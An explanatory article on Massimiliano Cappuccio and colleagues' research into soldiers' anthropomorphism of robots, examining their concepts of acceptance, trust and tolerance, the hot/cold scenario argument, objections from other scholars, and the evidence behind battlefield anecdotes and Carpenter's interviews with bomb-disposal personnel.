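# Massimiliano Cappuccio on Anthropomorphism in Military Human–Robot Teams

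## Cappuccio's work on soldiers and robots, and the terms it uses

Soldiers who work with robots sometimes treat them as comrades, giving them names, talking to them and getting upset when one is destroyed. Massimiliano Cappuccio, a philosopher of cognition at UNSW Canberra (the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy), asks how this habit affects a military team, and whether armed forces should try to eliminate it or make use of it. In two 2021 papers, he and two colleagues argued that armed forces cannot easily get rid of the habit, and that it can help a team as well as endanger it.

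### The authors and the two papers

Cappuccio's background is in embodied cognitive science, which studies how the body and its skills shape thought. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on empathy, and much of his later work concerns skill in sport. UNSW's *Dr Max Cappuccio* profile, which includes publications up to 2026, lists him as a research fellow in the School of Engineering and Technology and deputy director of the Values in Defence and Security Technology group. In "Sympathy for Dolores" (2019, listed on PhilPeople), he and two co-authors used virtue ethics to argue that social robots deserve moral consideration.

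Jai Galliott, a former Royal Australian Navy officer who directed the same values group, brought military experience. His biography from a 2018–19 fellowship at West Point's Modern War Institute, *Jai Galliott*, mentions a $1 million project for the US Department of Defense on soldiers' tolerance for autonomous systems. Eduardo Sandoval came from social robotics, the study of robots that interact with people. He is now deputy director of UNSW's Creative Robotics Lab, according to the university's *Creating a community* (2026).

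The better known of the two papers, "Saving Private Robot", appeared online in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in February 2021 and in print in December 2022, which is why some lists date it to 2022. It is a position paper and reports no data of its own. Its companion, Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, is more openly philosophical. It compares theories of social cognition, the mental processes by which people recognise other agents and make sense of their behaviour, to find which best explains why soldiers see purposes in machines. It also reports no experiments, and Cappuccio and his co-authors say that empirical work on how soldiers experience such machines has barely begun.

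The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Minerva Initiative, the US Defense Department's social science programme, funded both papers under a single award. The companion paper also acknowledges support from the Australian government. These funders have a practical interest in making soldiers and machines work well together, and the companion paper has the same aim. It starts from forecasts that autonomous systems will shape future warfare, then discusses how to design them and train troops for them.

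### Anthropomorphism and the machines that prompt it

Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human characteristics to things that are not human. These characteristics can be simple, as when someone sees a machine as heading for a goal and noticing what is in its way, or more complex, as when someone credits the machine with beliefs, desires and plans.

The distinction Cappuccio and colleagues emphasise most is between implicit and explicit anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism is implicit when a person responds to a machine as if it were alive, without reflection, and explicit when the person says or judges that the machine has human traits. For example, a soldier who works with a bomb-disposal robot, which is usually remote-controlled, anthropomorphises it implicitly if she winces when a blast tears off its arm. If she tells the squad afterwards that the robot was brave, she anthropomorphises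 it explicitly.

The two forms are partly independent. The soldier can wince and still sincerely believe that robots are mindless equipment, and an analyst may judge software to be truly intelligent yet feel nothing towards it. So a soldier's assurance that "it's only a machine" is poor evidence of how she will react when the machine is under fire.

The definition of the explicit form is looser than it looks, however, because the authors identify it by what people say but also place it at the level of conscious, rational evaluation. A crew that paints a name on its robot as a joke, for example, has described it in human terms but may not have made any judgment about it. This matters because names and remarks are among the easiest signs of anthropomorphism to collect, and they don't show by themselves which level of the mind produced them.

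Attachment is an emotional bond that makes the user want to protect the robot or grieve its loss. People often anthropomorphize machines without forming this bond. For example, a pilot may see an enemy drone's turn as an attempt to escape, attributing an intention to the drone without feeling any fondness for it.

Cappuccio and his coauthors use the term autonomous artificial agents for robots, unmanned vehicles and digital avatars that run on AI and choose some of their own actions. One example is Loyal Wingman, a combat drone that Boeing was developing with the US and Australian air forces to fly in formation with crewed fighters and protect them. Another is Australian software that advises units in complex operations through virtual human characters. They call a military team of humans and such agents a hybrid team. Writing in 2021, they thought the machines could complement soldiers but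 not replace them, because the machines understood too little of the context of their own decisions.

The term fits some of the best-known cases badly. The companion paper's main examples of attachment come from soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who worked with bomb-disposal robots, which a human operator usually steers. The paper can still include these cases because it treats autonomy as a scale with full remote control at the bottom. But a soldier who drives a robot all day is in some sense watching it carry out her own decisions, and it isn't obvious that she would feel the same about a machine that makes its own.

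### Acceptance, trust and tolerance

Soldiers' willingness to work with a robot depends on more than whether they see it as human. The 2021 companion paper takes two measures, acceptance and trust, from research on civilian robots and a third, tolerance, from Galliott's earlier work. In *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, Galliott (2018) complained that military leaders saw the relationship between soldier and machine as a matter of trust, and trust as a problem for engineers. He argued that engineering was only part of the challenge.

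In 2023 Cappuccio and Galliott, now with the social psychologist Friederike Eyssel and the management scholar Alessandro Lanteri, published a paper that redefined all three terms. They argued that researchers had conflated acceptance and trust. The idea of acceptance came from a 1989 model that explained why people take up new technology by how useful and easy to use it seemed. Trust came from social psychology, where it described alliances between people. Over the years the two ideas came to overlap, until some researchers counted trust as a component of acceptance and others did the reverse. The paper separated them by tying acceptance to the experience of working with the machine and trust to the results of its work.

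| Term | Meaning in the 2021 companion paper | Meaning in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | How likeable and credible a robot is as a companion and co-worker | Willingness to treat a robot as a legitimate co-worker or partner in interaction |
| Trust | Expectations about the robot's intelligence and competence | Willingness to rely on a robot to do its task well and to delegate work to it |
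| Tolerance | How easily people hand machines the authority for decisions that only humans used to make | Resistance to anxiety and hostility about autonomous machines in general |

Tolerance is the term whose meaning changed most. In 2021 it meant a willingness to hand over authority. By 2023 that willingness was part of trust, and tolerance meant a kind of immunity to Autonomy Estrangement, the authors' term for the anxious or hostile feeling that machines control, or soon will control, human life.

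On this account, acceptance and trust come mainly from experience with a particular machine. A researcher would ask whether it was pleasant to work with and did the job. Tolerance depends on beliefs about machines in general, and often about what ought to happen, such as whether a machine should ever hold a certain post. People pick up these beliefs from stories and headlines, sometimes before they have met a robot, and good experiences with robots may do little to change them. The authors don't treat low tolerance as an error in itself. They remark that if killer robots really had taken over the world, the survivors' low tolerance would be perfectly justified.

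### The airbase

The case for a third measure is based on a story about an imagined airbase, which Lanteri, Cappuccio and colleagues retell in plainer terms on a London School of Economics blog. The base introduces a robot to carry bulky components from one end of a very long hangar to the other. All seems well for a few weeks, but then the supervisors report that the ground crew has almost entirely stopped using the robot and that some of them once tried to sabotage it.

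Interviewers find nothing wrong with the robot. The crew members call it useful and reasonably reliable, they like its friendly interface, and most of them express sympathy for it. Many are still inclined to treat it as a teammate. But they fear that if a robot goes back and forth between the two teams at opposite ends of the hangar, the teams will see less of each other and get on worse. People also worry about their jobs if more robots follow, although management has no such plan. Some managers think it morally wrong to give the work to a machine.

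The crew never lowered its opinion of the robot as a partner or of the robot's work, so the authors conclude that another attitude, low tolerance, must have caused the rejection. They consider a simpler explanation, that the new worries belong to acceptance or trust, and reply that the crew never revised its judgement on either.

In a story, though, the authors decide what the crew revises. The scenario shows that the three attitudes could change independently, but it cannot show how often they do. One of the crew's reasons also fits the definition poorly. The fear that two teams will drift apart concerns what this robot does in this hangar, and someone could feel it without holding any general view of autonomous machines. Someone who wanted to keep only two measures could count it under acceptance, as a judgement about how well the robot fits into the crew's working life. The worry about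 redundancy and the moral objection are better examples of what the authors have in mind.

The 2023 paper offers two draft questionnaires but reports no data. The tolerance questionnaire covers five concerns: disruption of familiar ways of living and working, disruption of social and political life, redundancy, loss of authority, and loss of human uniqueness. Respondents rate from 0 to 4 how much they agree with a series of beliefs, and the researcher adds up the ratings. The other questionnaire, meant to detect Autonomy Estrangement, covers feelings and wishes.

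There are also six hypotheses for others to test. Low tolerance should increase estrangement and so discourage people from using autonomous machines. The most extreme hostility should trace back to organised anti-technology movements. Tolerance should vary with personality traits such as neuroticism. Intolerance of machines should share a root with intolerance of other people. Early education and information should work best as prevention. The sixth is that people hide intolerance more than they hide low acceptance or trust, sometimes even from themselves. If so, the tolerance questionnaire would be less reliable, because it depends on people reporting their beliefs candidly.

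Cappuccio and Galliott have both continued to work on the subject. UNSW (2023) announced a conference, part of a project directed by Cappuccio, whose themes included acceptance, trust, tolerance and anthropomorphism in soldier–robot teams. Galliott has since published survey work with Australian officer cadets.

### The right amount of trust

None of the three measures shows whether a soldier trusts a robot as much as she should. Researchers use the term trust calibration for matching the trust placed in a machine to its actual reliability. A soldier who expects more of the robot than it can deliver overtrusts it, and one who expects less undertrusts it. *Trusted Partners*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addresses the dangers of both breakdowns in trust and excessive, uncritical trust. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*,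 writes that military teams of humans and machines need appropriate levels of trust, which can vary with the context.

Suppose a robot finds nine in ten buried charges on a paved road but only six in ten in rubble. An engineer who expects nine in ten everywhere is well calibrated on the road but overtrusts the robot once the patrol reaches a ruined village, even though her attitude hasn't changed. Being well calibrated also differs from using the robot a lot. On the road, she may know the true detection rate, decide that one missed charge in ten is too many, and have people sweep the ground again.

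Liking a robot is different from either. The airbase crew liked its robot but stopped using it. An operator who is strongly attached to a robot might keep it from a dangerous job because he can't bear to lose it, even if he is fully confident it would do the job well. And a pilot can find a drone's warnings irritating but still act on every one. Whether that is right depends on how often the warnings are correct.

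Anthropomorphism can affect all of this at once. Cappuccio and colleagues cite research in social robotics that links human-like behaviour in a robot to greater likeability and perceived intelligence, and links those in turn to more resilient trust. But lifelike movement does not make a robot better at finding explosives. The extra trust therefore brings users who trusted the robot too little closer to an accurate view of it, but makes users overconfident if their trust was already about right. Researchers can measure soldiers' fondness for a robot with a questionnaire and how often they use it with a log, but to find out whether the soldiers' trust is well calibrated, they also need the robot's error rate under the conditions in which it was used.

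## The argument that treating robots as human can help a team, and the objections

Cappuccio and colleagues think designers should make use of lifelike movement, even though it can raise a soldier's trust in a robot without making the robot any better at its job. They argue that soldiers and machines can coordinate in a fight only if each side can quickly tell what the other is about to do. Soldiers read machines with the same abilities they use to read people, and armed forces can't switch those abilities off, so engineers should build machines that suit those abilities. Both 2021 papers make this case, and the companion paper sets out the theory behind it.

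### Reading minds by inference or by feel

Suppose a ground robot stops short of a doorway and turns its camera to the left. The soldier behind it immediately interprets this as a check for an ambush. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how she arrives at this interpretation.

According to one group of theories, she infers why the robot stopped. Supporters of theory of mind think she uses everyday knowledge of how people think to model what is going on inside the robot. On the intentional stance theory, she works out which beliefs and desires would make it rational to stop there, and attributes those to the robot. On the teleological stance theory, she only has to connect a goal (getting through the door safely), an action (stopping) and the surroundings (a blind corner), without attributing beliefs or desires to the robot.

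According to the rival, embodied theories, her understanding is a skill, more like catching a ball than solving a puzzle. On theories of empathy, she knows from her own experience how it feels to stop and peer round a corner, and transfers that feeling to the robot's body by analogy. Interaction theorists attribute her understanding to her exchanges with the robot, since they have cleared doorways together and each has learned to respond to the other. Ecological psychologists hold that she sees the scene in terms of what it lets her and the robot do, so she takes the robot's stop as a cue to cover the left side.

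Cappuccio and colleagues think the embodied theories fit combat better because the responses they describe are automatic. But they keep both groups of theories and use them to explain different levels of the mind. The embodied theories explain implicit, unreflective anthropomorphism, and the inferential theories explain explicit judgements. The division isn't exact, because the teleological stance is an inferential theory, yet they place its inferences below the level of beliefs that a person could put into words. No experiments support this two-level account, so it remains a proposal about which existing theories explain which level.

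### Bonding with a machine that feels nothing

The two-level account explains how soldiers can grieve for a wrecked robot, or take risks to save one, while knowing that it has no feelings. Their knowledge belongs to one level and their bond to the other, so the two don't conflict. If the bond rested on a belief that the robot had feelings, the soldiers would be contradicting themselves.

The authors use this to reject two views of attachment. They attribute the first, that it is irrational, to Julie Carpenter, who has studied bomb-disposal teams, and to the writer P. W. Singer. The authors reply that good judgement in a complex situation normally draws on emotional and bodily responses as well as detached reasoning, so a response isn't defective just because it comes from the lower level. They attribute the second, that soldiers speak of robots as comrades only metaphorically, to the researchers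 Michael Barnes and William Evans. The authors reply that people personify things in words only because they already respond to them as if they were alive.

The first reply explains attachment better than it defends it. A visitor on a glass-floored viewing platform may know that the glass will hold and still be unable to step forward. Two levels of processing explain his fear, but he is still mistaken about the danger. Cappuccio and colleagues write that the embodied response does not necessarily compete with rational judgement. But when a soldier leaves cover to fetch a machine, the two do compete, and he acts on the wrong one. Cappuccio and colleagues can fairly claim that the general ability is worth having, as eyesight is despite optical illusions. But no theory of social cognition can settle how often it misleads soldiers or how much harm results.

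The reply to the metaphor view also fits poorly with the rest of the account. If the two levels are partly independent, as the authors say, a crew could presumably call its robot brave without any underlying lifelike response. The authors could answer that people learn to personify things through such responses as children and can later do it without them. That is plausible, but then some of what soldiers say about robots could be just a way of talking.

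### Hot and cold scenarios

The argument that treating robots as human has a practical benefit is based on attention. Cappuccio and colleagues call a scenario "hot" when it is fast, dangerous and emotionally charged, and the soldier has to act on what she sees and feels without stopping to analyse it. In "cold" scenarios, people have time to think, face little personal risk and usually work at a desk.

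In a hot scenario, a soldier who has to read a tablet to find out what her robot is doing must look away from the street, and the two tasks interfere with each other because they draw on the same mental resources. If the robot can follow a hand gesture, or show by the direction of its "gaze" where it is about to go, she can keep her attention and her hands for other things. She also needs less training, because she already knows how to point and how to follow a glance. Cappuccio and his coauthors expect anthropomorphism to have little effect on an intelligence analyst's desk work, because implicit responses mostly arise when people deal with a machine directly through their senses.

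The distinction between hot and cold combines several features that don't always occur together. Operators of bomb-disposal robots usually work from a distance, and their reported attachments to the robots formed over long periods of working together under stress, not in a few seconds of action. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, points to evidence that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with the people they target. Those bonds are with humans, but they show that working through a screen at a safe distance doesn't prevent emotional involvement. The distinction may therefore work well for the quick reading of movement but badly for attachment.

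The proposed benefits also come from reading a robot's movements. A soldier can follow a robot's glance without being upset when the robot is destroyed, so someone could accept the whole argument about attention and still want robots that nobody grows fond of. The authors don't show whether designers can get these benefits without also encouraging attachment.

### Human drivers and unmanned vehicles in one convoy

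The companion paper's most developed example is a military convoy in which human drivers escort others in formation with unmanned vehicles. It starts from ordinary traffic, where experienced drivers can often tell from the way a car moves that its driver is impatient, lost or about to turn. They know that the car has no intentions of its own, but they see the driver's intentions through it. People can see intentions even in simple geometric shapes, which can seem to flee, chase or hide as they move about on a flat surface.

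An unmanned vehicle whose software has learned from huge numbers of video clips of people driving will probably reproduce some of their telltale patterns, such as slowing and edging outwards before an obstacle. The human driver behind can then interpret its movements much as she would those of a manned vehicle, and adjust in time. If engineers filter those patterns out and leave only smooth, neutral motion, she loses information she is used to relying on and may become confused.

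Cappuccio and colleagues then ask whether the missing cues would disrupt the convoy or are only cosmetic. They admit that the evidence is sparse and rely on common sense and the practical knowledge of designers. Car makers, for instance, know that a vehicle's "face" gives it a personality that attracts certain buyers. But what attracts car buyers is little evidence of what helps a convoy keep formation under fire.

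A cue also helps only if it has the cause the observer thinks it has. A human driver who hesitates is usually unsure about the road, but software that copies the look of hesitation might produce it because of dust on a sensor. Even an obvious movement can be ambiguous. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves away when a person approaches. One observer might conclude that it is frightened and another that it is politely making room.

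The example also compares human-like cues only with no cues at all, leaving out other quick signals. Brake lights show the driver behind what is happening at a glance, and nobody thinks of them as human. A fair test would put the same drivers behind vehicles with human-like motion, vehicles with neutral motion, and vehicles with neutral motion plus a few well-chosen lights.

The last step of the argument is that armed forces should develop robot design and troop training together. Engineers would find out which movements soldiers already understand, and soldiers would learn what those movements mean on a particular machine. The authors expect this to reduce the time and cost needed to prepare a hybrid team. It would also help with the dusty sensor, since drivers could learn that a certain kind of hesitation means a fault. But much of the cue's advantage over a warning light was that drivers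 could understand it without being taught, and it would now depend partly on training.

People also differ in how they respond to human-like machines. Some are happy to have a robot as a companion, while others find the idea disturbing. The authors would ideally like military machines to detect such differences and adapt. That might suit each soldier, but a squad would find it harder to learn how a robot behaves if it treated each member differently.

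### When soldiers are most likely to anthropomorphise

Anthropomorphism varies with the situation as well as the person. The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed an influential explanation, the three-factor theory, in *On seeing human* (2007). The first factor is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the thing being anthropomorphised. The second is the need to understand and predict that thing's behaviour. The third is the desire for social contact, so people who lack a sense of connection to others should anthropomorphise more.

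Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, draws on "Saving Private Robot" to apply this account to soldiers. They should be most inclined to treat a machine as human when they know of features that justify the comparison, when their survival depends on the team holding together, and when they feel isolated or see machines as a threat. Johnson adds that AI based on machine learning should strengthen this tendency further, because its workings are obscure and soldiers have good reason to want to understand it.

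However, the theory doesn't imply that all soldiers are equally prone to anthropomorphism. It holds that a lack of human connection encourages the tendency, and a close-knit squad provides that connection. On that factor, a lone operator at a remote post should be more prone to it than an infantryman among friends. The theory also casts doubt on the claim about cold scenarios, because an analyst who works alone at night with software she can't explain has two of the three motives, even though she is in no danger and no hurry.

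The three-factor theory also differs from the embodied theories that Cappuccio and colleagues prefer for combat. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on anthropomorphism and children's voice assistants, describes the process in the three-factor theory as inference from what people know about themselves and other humans, which puts it closer to the inferential theories. The review also notes that people can use their own minds to simulate someone else's, so the approaches can coexist, but a prediction drawn from the three-factor theory does not confirm the embodied account.

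### The objection to human-shaped robots

In *Military robots should not look like a humans*, the legal scholars Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) start from the main justification for military robots, that they save lives, and argue that a human shape would cause deaths. They count as human-shaped any machine that could pass for a person at a distance because it has two legs, arms and roughly human height. No such robots were on the battlefield when they wrote, but they thought it reasonable to expect them, partly because stairs, doors and existing equipment suit human bodies.

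Their "epistemological threat" is that soldiers will mistake people for robots. Once an army fields humanoid machines, any figure in the distance might be one. Meeting an armed robot at close range could be fatal, so a soldier has good reason to fire early, from far away and with little information, at figures that will sometimes be people. A soldier who deliberately shot a civilian could also try to escape punishment by claiming that he thought he was shooting at a robot. Criminal law may excuse a genuine mistake of fact, as when a hunter shoots at what he reasonably takes to be a boar and kills a man.

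The soldier can't tell whether she is looking at a machine. That is a different problem from anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to a machine, so nothing in the 2021 companion paper answers it. The case for human-like cues also doesn't depend on a human shape, which the vehicles in the convoy don't have. A reader can accept the objection to humanoid robots and still want vehicles that move in ways people can interpret.

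The "patient threat" is closer to Cappuccio's subject. Soldiers know that the robot is a robot but care about it anyway, so they hesitate to sacrifice it or they risk human lives to save it. Mamak and Kowalczewska cite experiments in which some people were reluctant to sacrifice a robot to save humans. They concede that giving up the human shape would remove nearly all of the epistemological threat but only limit this one. Soldiers have become attached to robots that look nothing like people, and Mamak and Kowalczewska cite the robot ethicist Kate Darling's view that movement is crucial to such responses.

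Phillips and de Visser explain why a ban on shape would have this limit. They distinguish humanlikeness, a property of a robot's design, from anthropomorphism, a way people interpret the robot. They use the term "emergent anthropomorphism" for cases where people attribute human traits to a machine that nobody designed to be human-like. A rule about shape can't prevent that. A rule that also covered movement might weaken attachment, but it would remove the cues that are supposed to help the convoy.

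A compromise may be possible. In research that Phillips and de Visser describe, people inferred feelings and moral understanding from a robot's face, but inferred its ability to act on the physical world more from its body and limbs. Engineers could therefore leave off the face and keep the robot's movements easy to read. That should at least discourage soldiers from seeing the robot as a moral being, though they might still become fond of it after a year of patrols.

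### Trust, blame and deception

Johnson's objections apply to military AI of any shape. Soldiers who see human qualities in a system may overestimate its abilities and put less effort into shared tasks such as identifying targets. He notes that more advanced machines may, paradoxically, require more of their operators, who have to handle whatever falls outside the machine's training.

In *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, Johnson (2024) compares this with drivers who had anti-lock brakes and drove faster and closer to the car in front. He thinks the risk of unintended consequences is even higher with AI, because people know so little about how it makes decisions. The comparison shows that safety technology can make people careless, but it also weakens the link to anthropomorphism, since nobody thinks of brakes as human. People may rely too much on any system that usually works, and Johnson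 doesn't show how much a human-like manner adds to that reliance.

He also worries that calling a weapon "ethical" or "responsible" can suggest that it can feel compassion and reason morally, and that commanders may then treat it as a moral authority. Such language also blurs the difference between a machine that behaves ethically and people who use a machine ethically. This is explicit anthropomorphism, and armed forces can change their vocabulary more easily than their soldiers' reflexes.

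Johnson argues that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a human-like system, and may use the system as a scapegoat when it fails. That could make it harder to hold anyone to account for an unlawful killing. His 2024 article also allows that people may hold a machine's designers and human teammates more responsible if its decisions look human.

The argument for human-like cues also raises a worry about deception, because an enemy could train a drone to hide or fake them, for example by appearing to flee. Cappuccio and colleagues recognise that reading an opponent's drone correctly could decide a dogfight. But if a pilot reads his own wingman without thinking, he will probably read the enemy's feint without thinking too. Johnson treats this partly as an opportunity, since the side that deceives gains an advantage. Soldiers who may be deceived need training in when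 to distrust an impression as well as how to use one.

Johnson also fears that soldiers could care more about their machine teammates than about the people on the other side. He acknowledges in a footnote that soldiers in all-human teams also put their comrades ahead of the enemy. Still, preferring a machine to a person is morally worse than preferring one person to another.

Whether any of this is wrong may depend on the robot's role. *Anthropomorphic warbots and artificial humanity* (2025), a paper for the British International Studies Association's annual conference, rejects a universal ban on anthropomorphism as impractical and undesirable and proposes "responsible anthropomorphism". It considers military robots as users of force, as assistants to soldiers and as victims in war. The objections divide fairly well by role. Blame matters most when a robot uses force, misplaced trust matters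 most when it assists, and the patient threat arises when soldiers see it as a victim. But one robot can play all three roles within a few hours, and a face or voice that suits it as an assistant may also make soldiers reluctant to abandon it.

### Anecdotes on both sides

Cappuccio and colleagues call the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to risky behaviour scarce and "merely anecdotal", and conclude that it can't justify a general ban on human-like design. Johnson agrees, and describes much of his own discussion as conceptual and speculative. The lack of evidence is a reasonable argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that the benefits will often outweigh the risks, which Cappuccio and colleagues also claim.

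Their evidence of benefit is no stronger. Besides the car makers, they point to the Australian software that advises units through virtual human characters. Its developers could have used text and graphs, so the authors infer that the developers saw no reason to worry about distraction or risky behaviour. That choice doesn't show whether the characters helped soldiers make better decisions. Phillips and de Visser cite stronger evidence, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which anthropomorphism could improve people's interaction with robots, though the effects varied a good deal with the task, the setting and the design. They add that it is hard to know whether the benefits came from the robots' human-like features or from the human qualities people saw in them.

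The claim with the least support is that monitoring and training could easily counter the risk even if soldiers regularly became too attached to robots. The authors cite no study in which this worked. They also describe anthropomorphism as deep, probably innate and impossible to suppress entirely, so to be consistent they must mean that training would change how soldiers act on the feeling without removing it. This is possible, since soldiers do learn to act despite fear, but a hot scenario gives them the least time to overrule an impulse. Soldiers already know that robots have no feelings, so instead of a lecture they would need drills that made leaving the robot behind a habit. An army could test this by having two groups work with the same kind of robot for several months, drilling only one of them in abandoning it, and comparing how quickly each group gave it up in an exercise.

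## Reports from units that use robots

Most of the anecdotes about soldiers' bonds with robots come from American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cappuccio and colleagues mention robots that soldiers named and mourned, one that its team wanted repaired instead of replaced, and one that a soldier risked his life to save. Few of the published stories come directly from the soldiers involved. The best first-hand evidence is Carpenter's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, which is based on interviews with 23 US bomb-disposal personnel and whose findings are more mixed than the anecdotes.

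### The robot that soldiers wanted repaired

Cappuccio and colleagues retell a story from P. W. Singer in which a damaged robot's "teammates" asked headquarters to fix its parts rather than replace them, so that it would remain the same individual. The earliest version seems to be a Reuters report that the NZ Herald carried in May 2006. Colin Angle, chief executive of the robot manufacturer iRobot, had told a technology conference about soldiers in Iraq who named their robot Scooby Doo and grieved when an explosion destroyed it after 35 successful missions. Angle said one soldier begged the repair technicians, "Please fix Scooby Doo because he saved my life."

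That report doesn't mention the soldier refusing a replacement or caring about the robot's identity. Angle also had a commercial reason to tell the story. His company had recently sold shares to the public, it was supplying the US Navy with more of the same robots, and he hoped to build machines that civilians would feel the same way about. Retellings soon left him out. Engadget's *Soldiers bond with bots on battlefield* (2006), for example, quotes the operator's plea without mentioning that the manufacturer had relayed it.

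Still, it is fairly well documented that the robot existed and that its owner wanted it repaired. According to eWeek's *iRobot Takes Military Bots for a Test Drive*, the owner shipped the pieces back to the United States, hoping to have it repaired. Someone had written a tally on one of the internal components: 17 improvised explosive devices, one car bomb and one unexploded munition. This total of 19 doesn't necessarily conflict with Angle's figure of 35 missions, since a robot can complete a mission without destroying anything.

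The soldier's motive is harder to establish. One of the men Carpenter interviewed, whom she calls Brady, explained that each robot has its own quirks, such as looser or tighter controls. If he lost one after four months, he would have to learn a new one. A soldier could want his old robot back just to avoid that.

### The run under fire and the funerals

Cappuccio and colleagues describe the rescue as a documented case but cite no source. A likely origin is another of Singer's stories. In 2009, Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren* reported his account of an unnamed bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot.

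Live Science treats the run as an example of a bond, but the soldier may have had other reasons. In *Excerpt from the Book*, a passage from *Wired for War*, Singer puts the cost of one destroyed bomb-disposal robot at $150,000. Recovering robots was also a normal part of the work, and a team leader told Carpenter that someone might have to go and get one that was stuck or had lost its connection. A team without a robot might also have to send a person to the next bomb. Running through machine-gun fire is still extreme, and affection may have played a part, but nobody can say how much without the soldier's own explanation.

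Reports of ceremonies are more common. *Robots on the battlefield* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007) describes soldiers giving their robots names, honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts", after the medal for wounded troops, and Singer told Live Science about a military funeral for a robot. The most detailed funeral story is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a Reddit user whom Schroeder quotes in the Daily Dot. The user said that some infantrymen he worked with had lost a small scout robot at Taji, in Iraq, and they supposedly awarded it two medals and buried it with a 21-gun salute.

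Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, later told what appears to be the same story as a full scene, with an open grave, a bugle and a temperature of 114 degrees. In its version the robot is called Boomer, the mourners include members of an elite bomb-disposal unit, and the medals date from 2013. That year is probably when the Reddit comment was written, not when the ceremony took place, because US combat forces had left Iraq by the end of 2011. The ceremony may well have happened, but soldiers also hold mock ceremonies to amuse themselves, and an outsider can't tell from a gun salute how serious the people firing it were.

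### The mine-clearing test

Hoijtink and Tröstl, in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*, retell another much-repeated story, which comes from a 2007 *Washington Post* article by Joel Garreau. At an army test site in the Arizona desert, soldiers watched a robot modelled on a stick insect clear mines by setting them off. It lost a leg with each explosion and kept going until it was dragging itself along on the last one. In Garreau's telling, the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

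Two documents from the 1990s support the background to the colonel's decision, but neither records the decision itself. Mark Tilden, the Los Alamos National Laboratory scientist who designed the robot, proposed cheap, solar-powered walking machines that would step on mines and keep going after losing part of a leg in *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines* (1995). He had prototypes but thought the technology was too slow for military use, and recommended it for clearing farmland after wars. *Minesweeping robots apply to the US Army* (Arthur, 1996) reported that he was negotiating to clear a US Army range a year later.

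Arthur's article does show that Tilden already expected this kind of reaction. He told Arthur that a minesweeping robot mustn't look cute, because people would get attached to it and "won't send it out to do its job". The story of the colonel fits that belief almost too well, since even an insect-like machine aroused too much sympathy. If the story is accurate, it is a good example of implicit anthropomorphism, because the robot's movement alone disturbed an experienced officer. It doesn't illustrate attachment well, because nothing in it suggests that the colonel had worked with this robot or owed it anything.

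### Carpenter's interviews

Carpenter recruited her participants in 2011, mostly by asking participants to suggest others, but also through social media, email and fliers. She interviewed 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49. Fifteen served or had served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps. Each session lasted about an hour, including a questionnaire and roughly 40 minutes of interview. She excluded anyone whose only experience was with drones or fully autonomous robots, so the interviews are about machines that a person steers.

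On the questionnaire, every participant defined a robot as a tool, device or machine. Many then described their own robots in other terms. Brady's team had a robot called Elly in the dissertation (Carpenter changed the names of people and robots). He talked to it at the controls, coaxing it with "C'mon honey", and called the team's robots almost part of the family. Wade compared his robot, Fido, to a dog. He kept it clean and charged, partly because if something happened to it, he would have to do the next job himself.

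Some names were jokes about loneliness. Connor's team often slept in its truck with the robot in the centre aisle, and the youngest member called it Danielle so that he would "have a woman to cuddle with at night". After an explosion destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for later robots, often choosing those of film stars and musicians. Jed, a Navy team leader, said that one of his teams, which was younger and more playful, had named its robots, while an older team had never got round to it. People also seemed more likely to name a particular robot if they spent more time with it.

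Feelings about a robot's destruction were mixed, sometimes within the same answer. Jed described anger, some melancholy and relief that the explosion had hit the robot and not the team. He was angry partly because he had lost a capability and was closer to having to leave the truck himself. He ended with "Poor little fella." Ben spoke of a sense of loss but said it was nowhere near that of seeing a friend wounded. When a bomb destroyed a colleague's robot, somebody put up a sign at the base, written as if by the robot, asking the man why he had killed it.

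Others felt little affection. Aaron said he mostly felt anger and frustration towards robots, because they lost their radio link or began spinning in circles for no apparent reason. Several people who valued the robots highly also doubted that they would work when needed. This supports separating liking from trust, and suggests that frequent faults can keep an operator's trust low however much he appreciates the machine.

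Carpenter concluded that participants spoke of attachment in three ways. Some saw the robot as a humanlike companion, some as a pet or mascot, and some as an extension of themselves or another operator. David called his robot "an extension of my hands", and Simon said that you could recognise an operator's attitude from the way the robot moved. This last kind of attachment fits badly with the 2021 papers, because an operator who feels that the robot is part of him isn't attributing a separate mind to it. He might protect it for much the same reason he protects his hands.

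Cappuccio and colleagues deny that soldiers personify robots only as a way of talking, and the interviews give mixed evidence on this. Carpenter describes the naming and other humanlike treatment as deliberate, self-aware and humorous, which favours the view they reject. Jed's explanation is closer to their own view. He said a robot isn't like a hammer or a wrench, because you see it moving, seemingly by itself, and doing work that could have killed you, so you begin to "lend a little humanity to it".

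### What Carpenter found and what she feared

Carpenter asked participants how they made decisions when a robot was in immediate danger, and she reports that the danger did not affect those decisions. Rashad said the whole reason for using robots was that they were expendable. Brady answered "yes and no", but his "yes" referred to the trouble of learning a new machine. When the alternative was sending a person in a bomb suit, he sent the robot.

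This is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether attachment endangers missions, and it suggests that attachment does not, but the evidence has obvious weaknesses. Bomb-disposal personnel pride themselves on skill and control, so admitting they had risked a colleague for a robot would have been embarrassing. Carpenter had no mission records to compare with their answers. She also wrote that she had less information on decisions than on other subjects and recommended further research. Her 23 participants were recruited largely through one another, so she could not estimate how common any reaction was in the profession.

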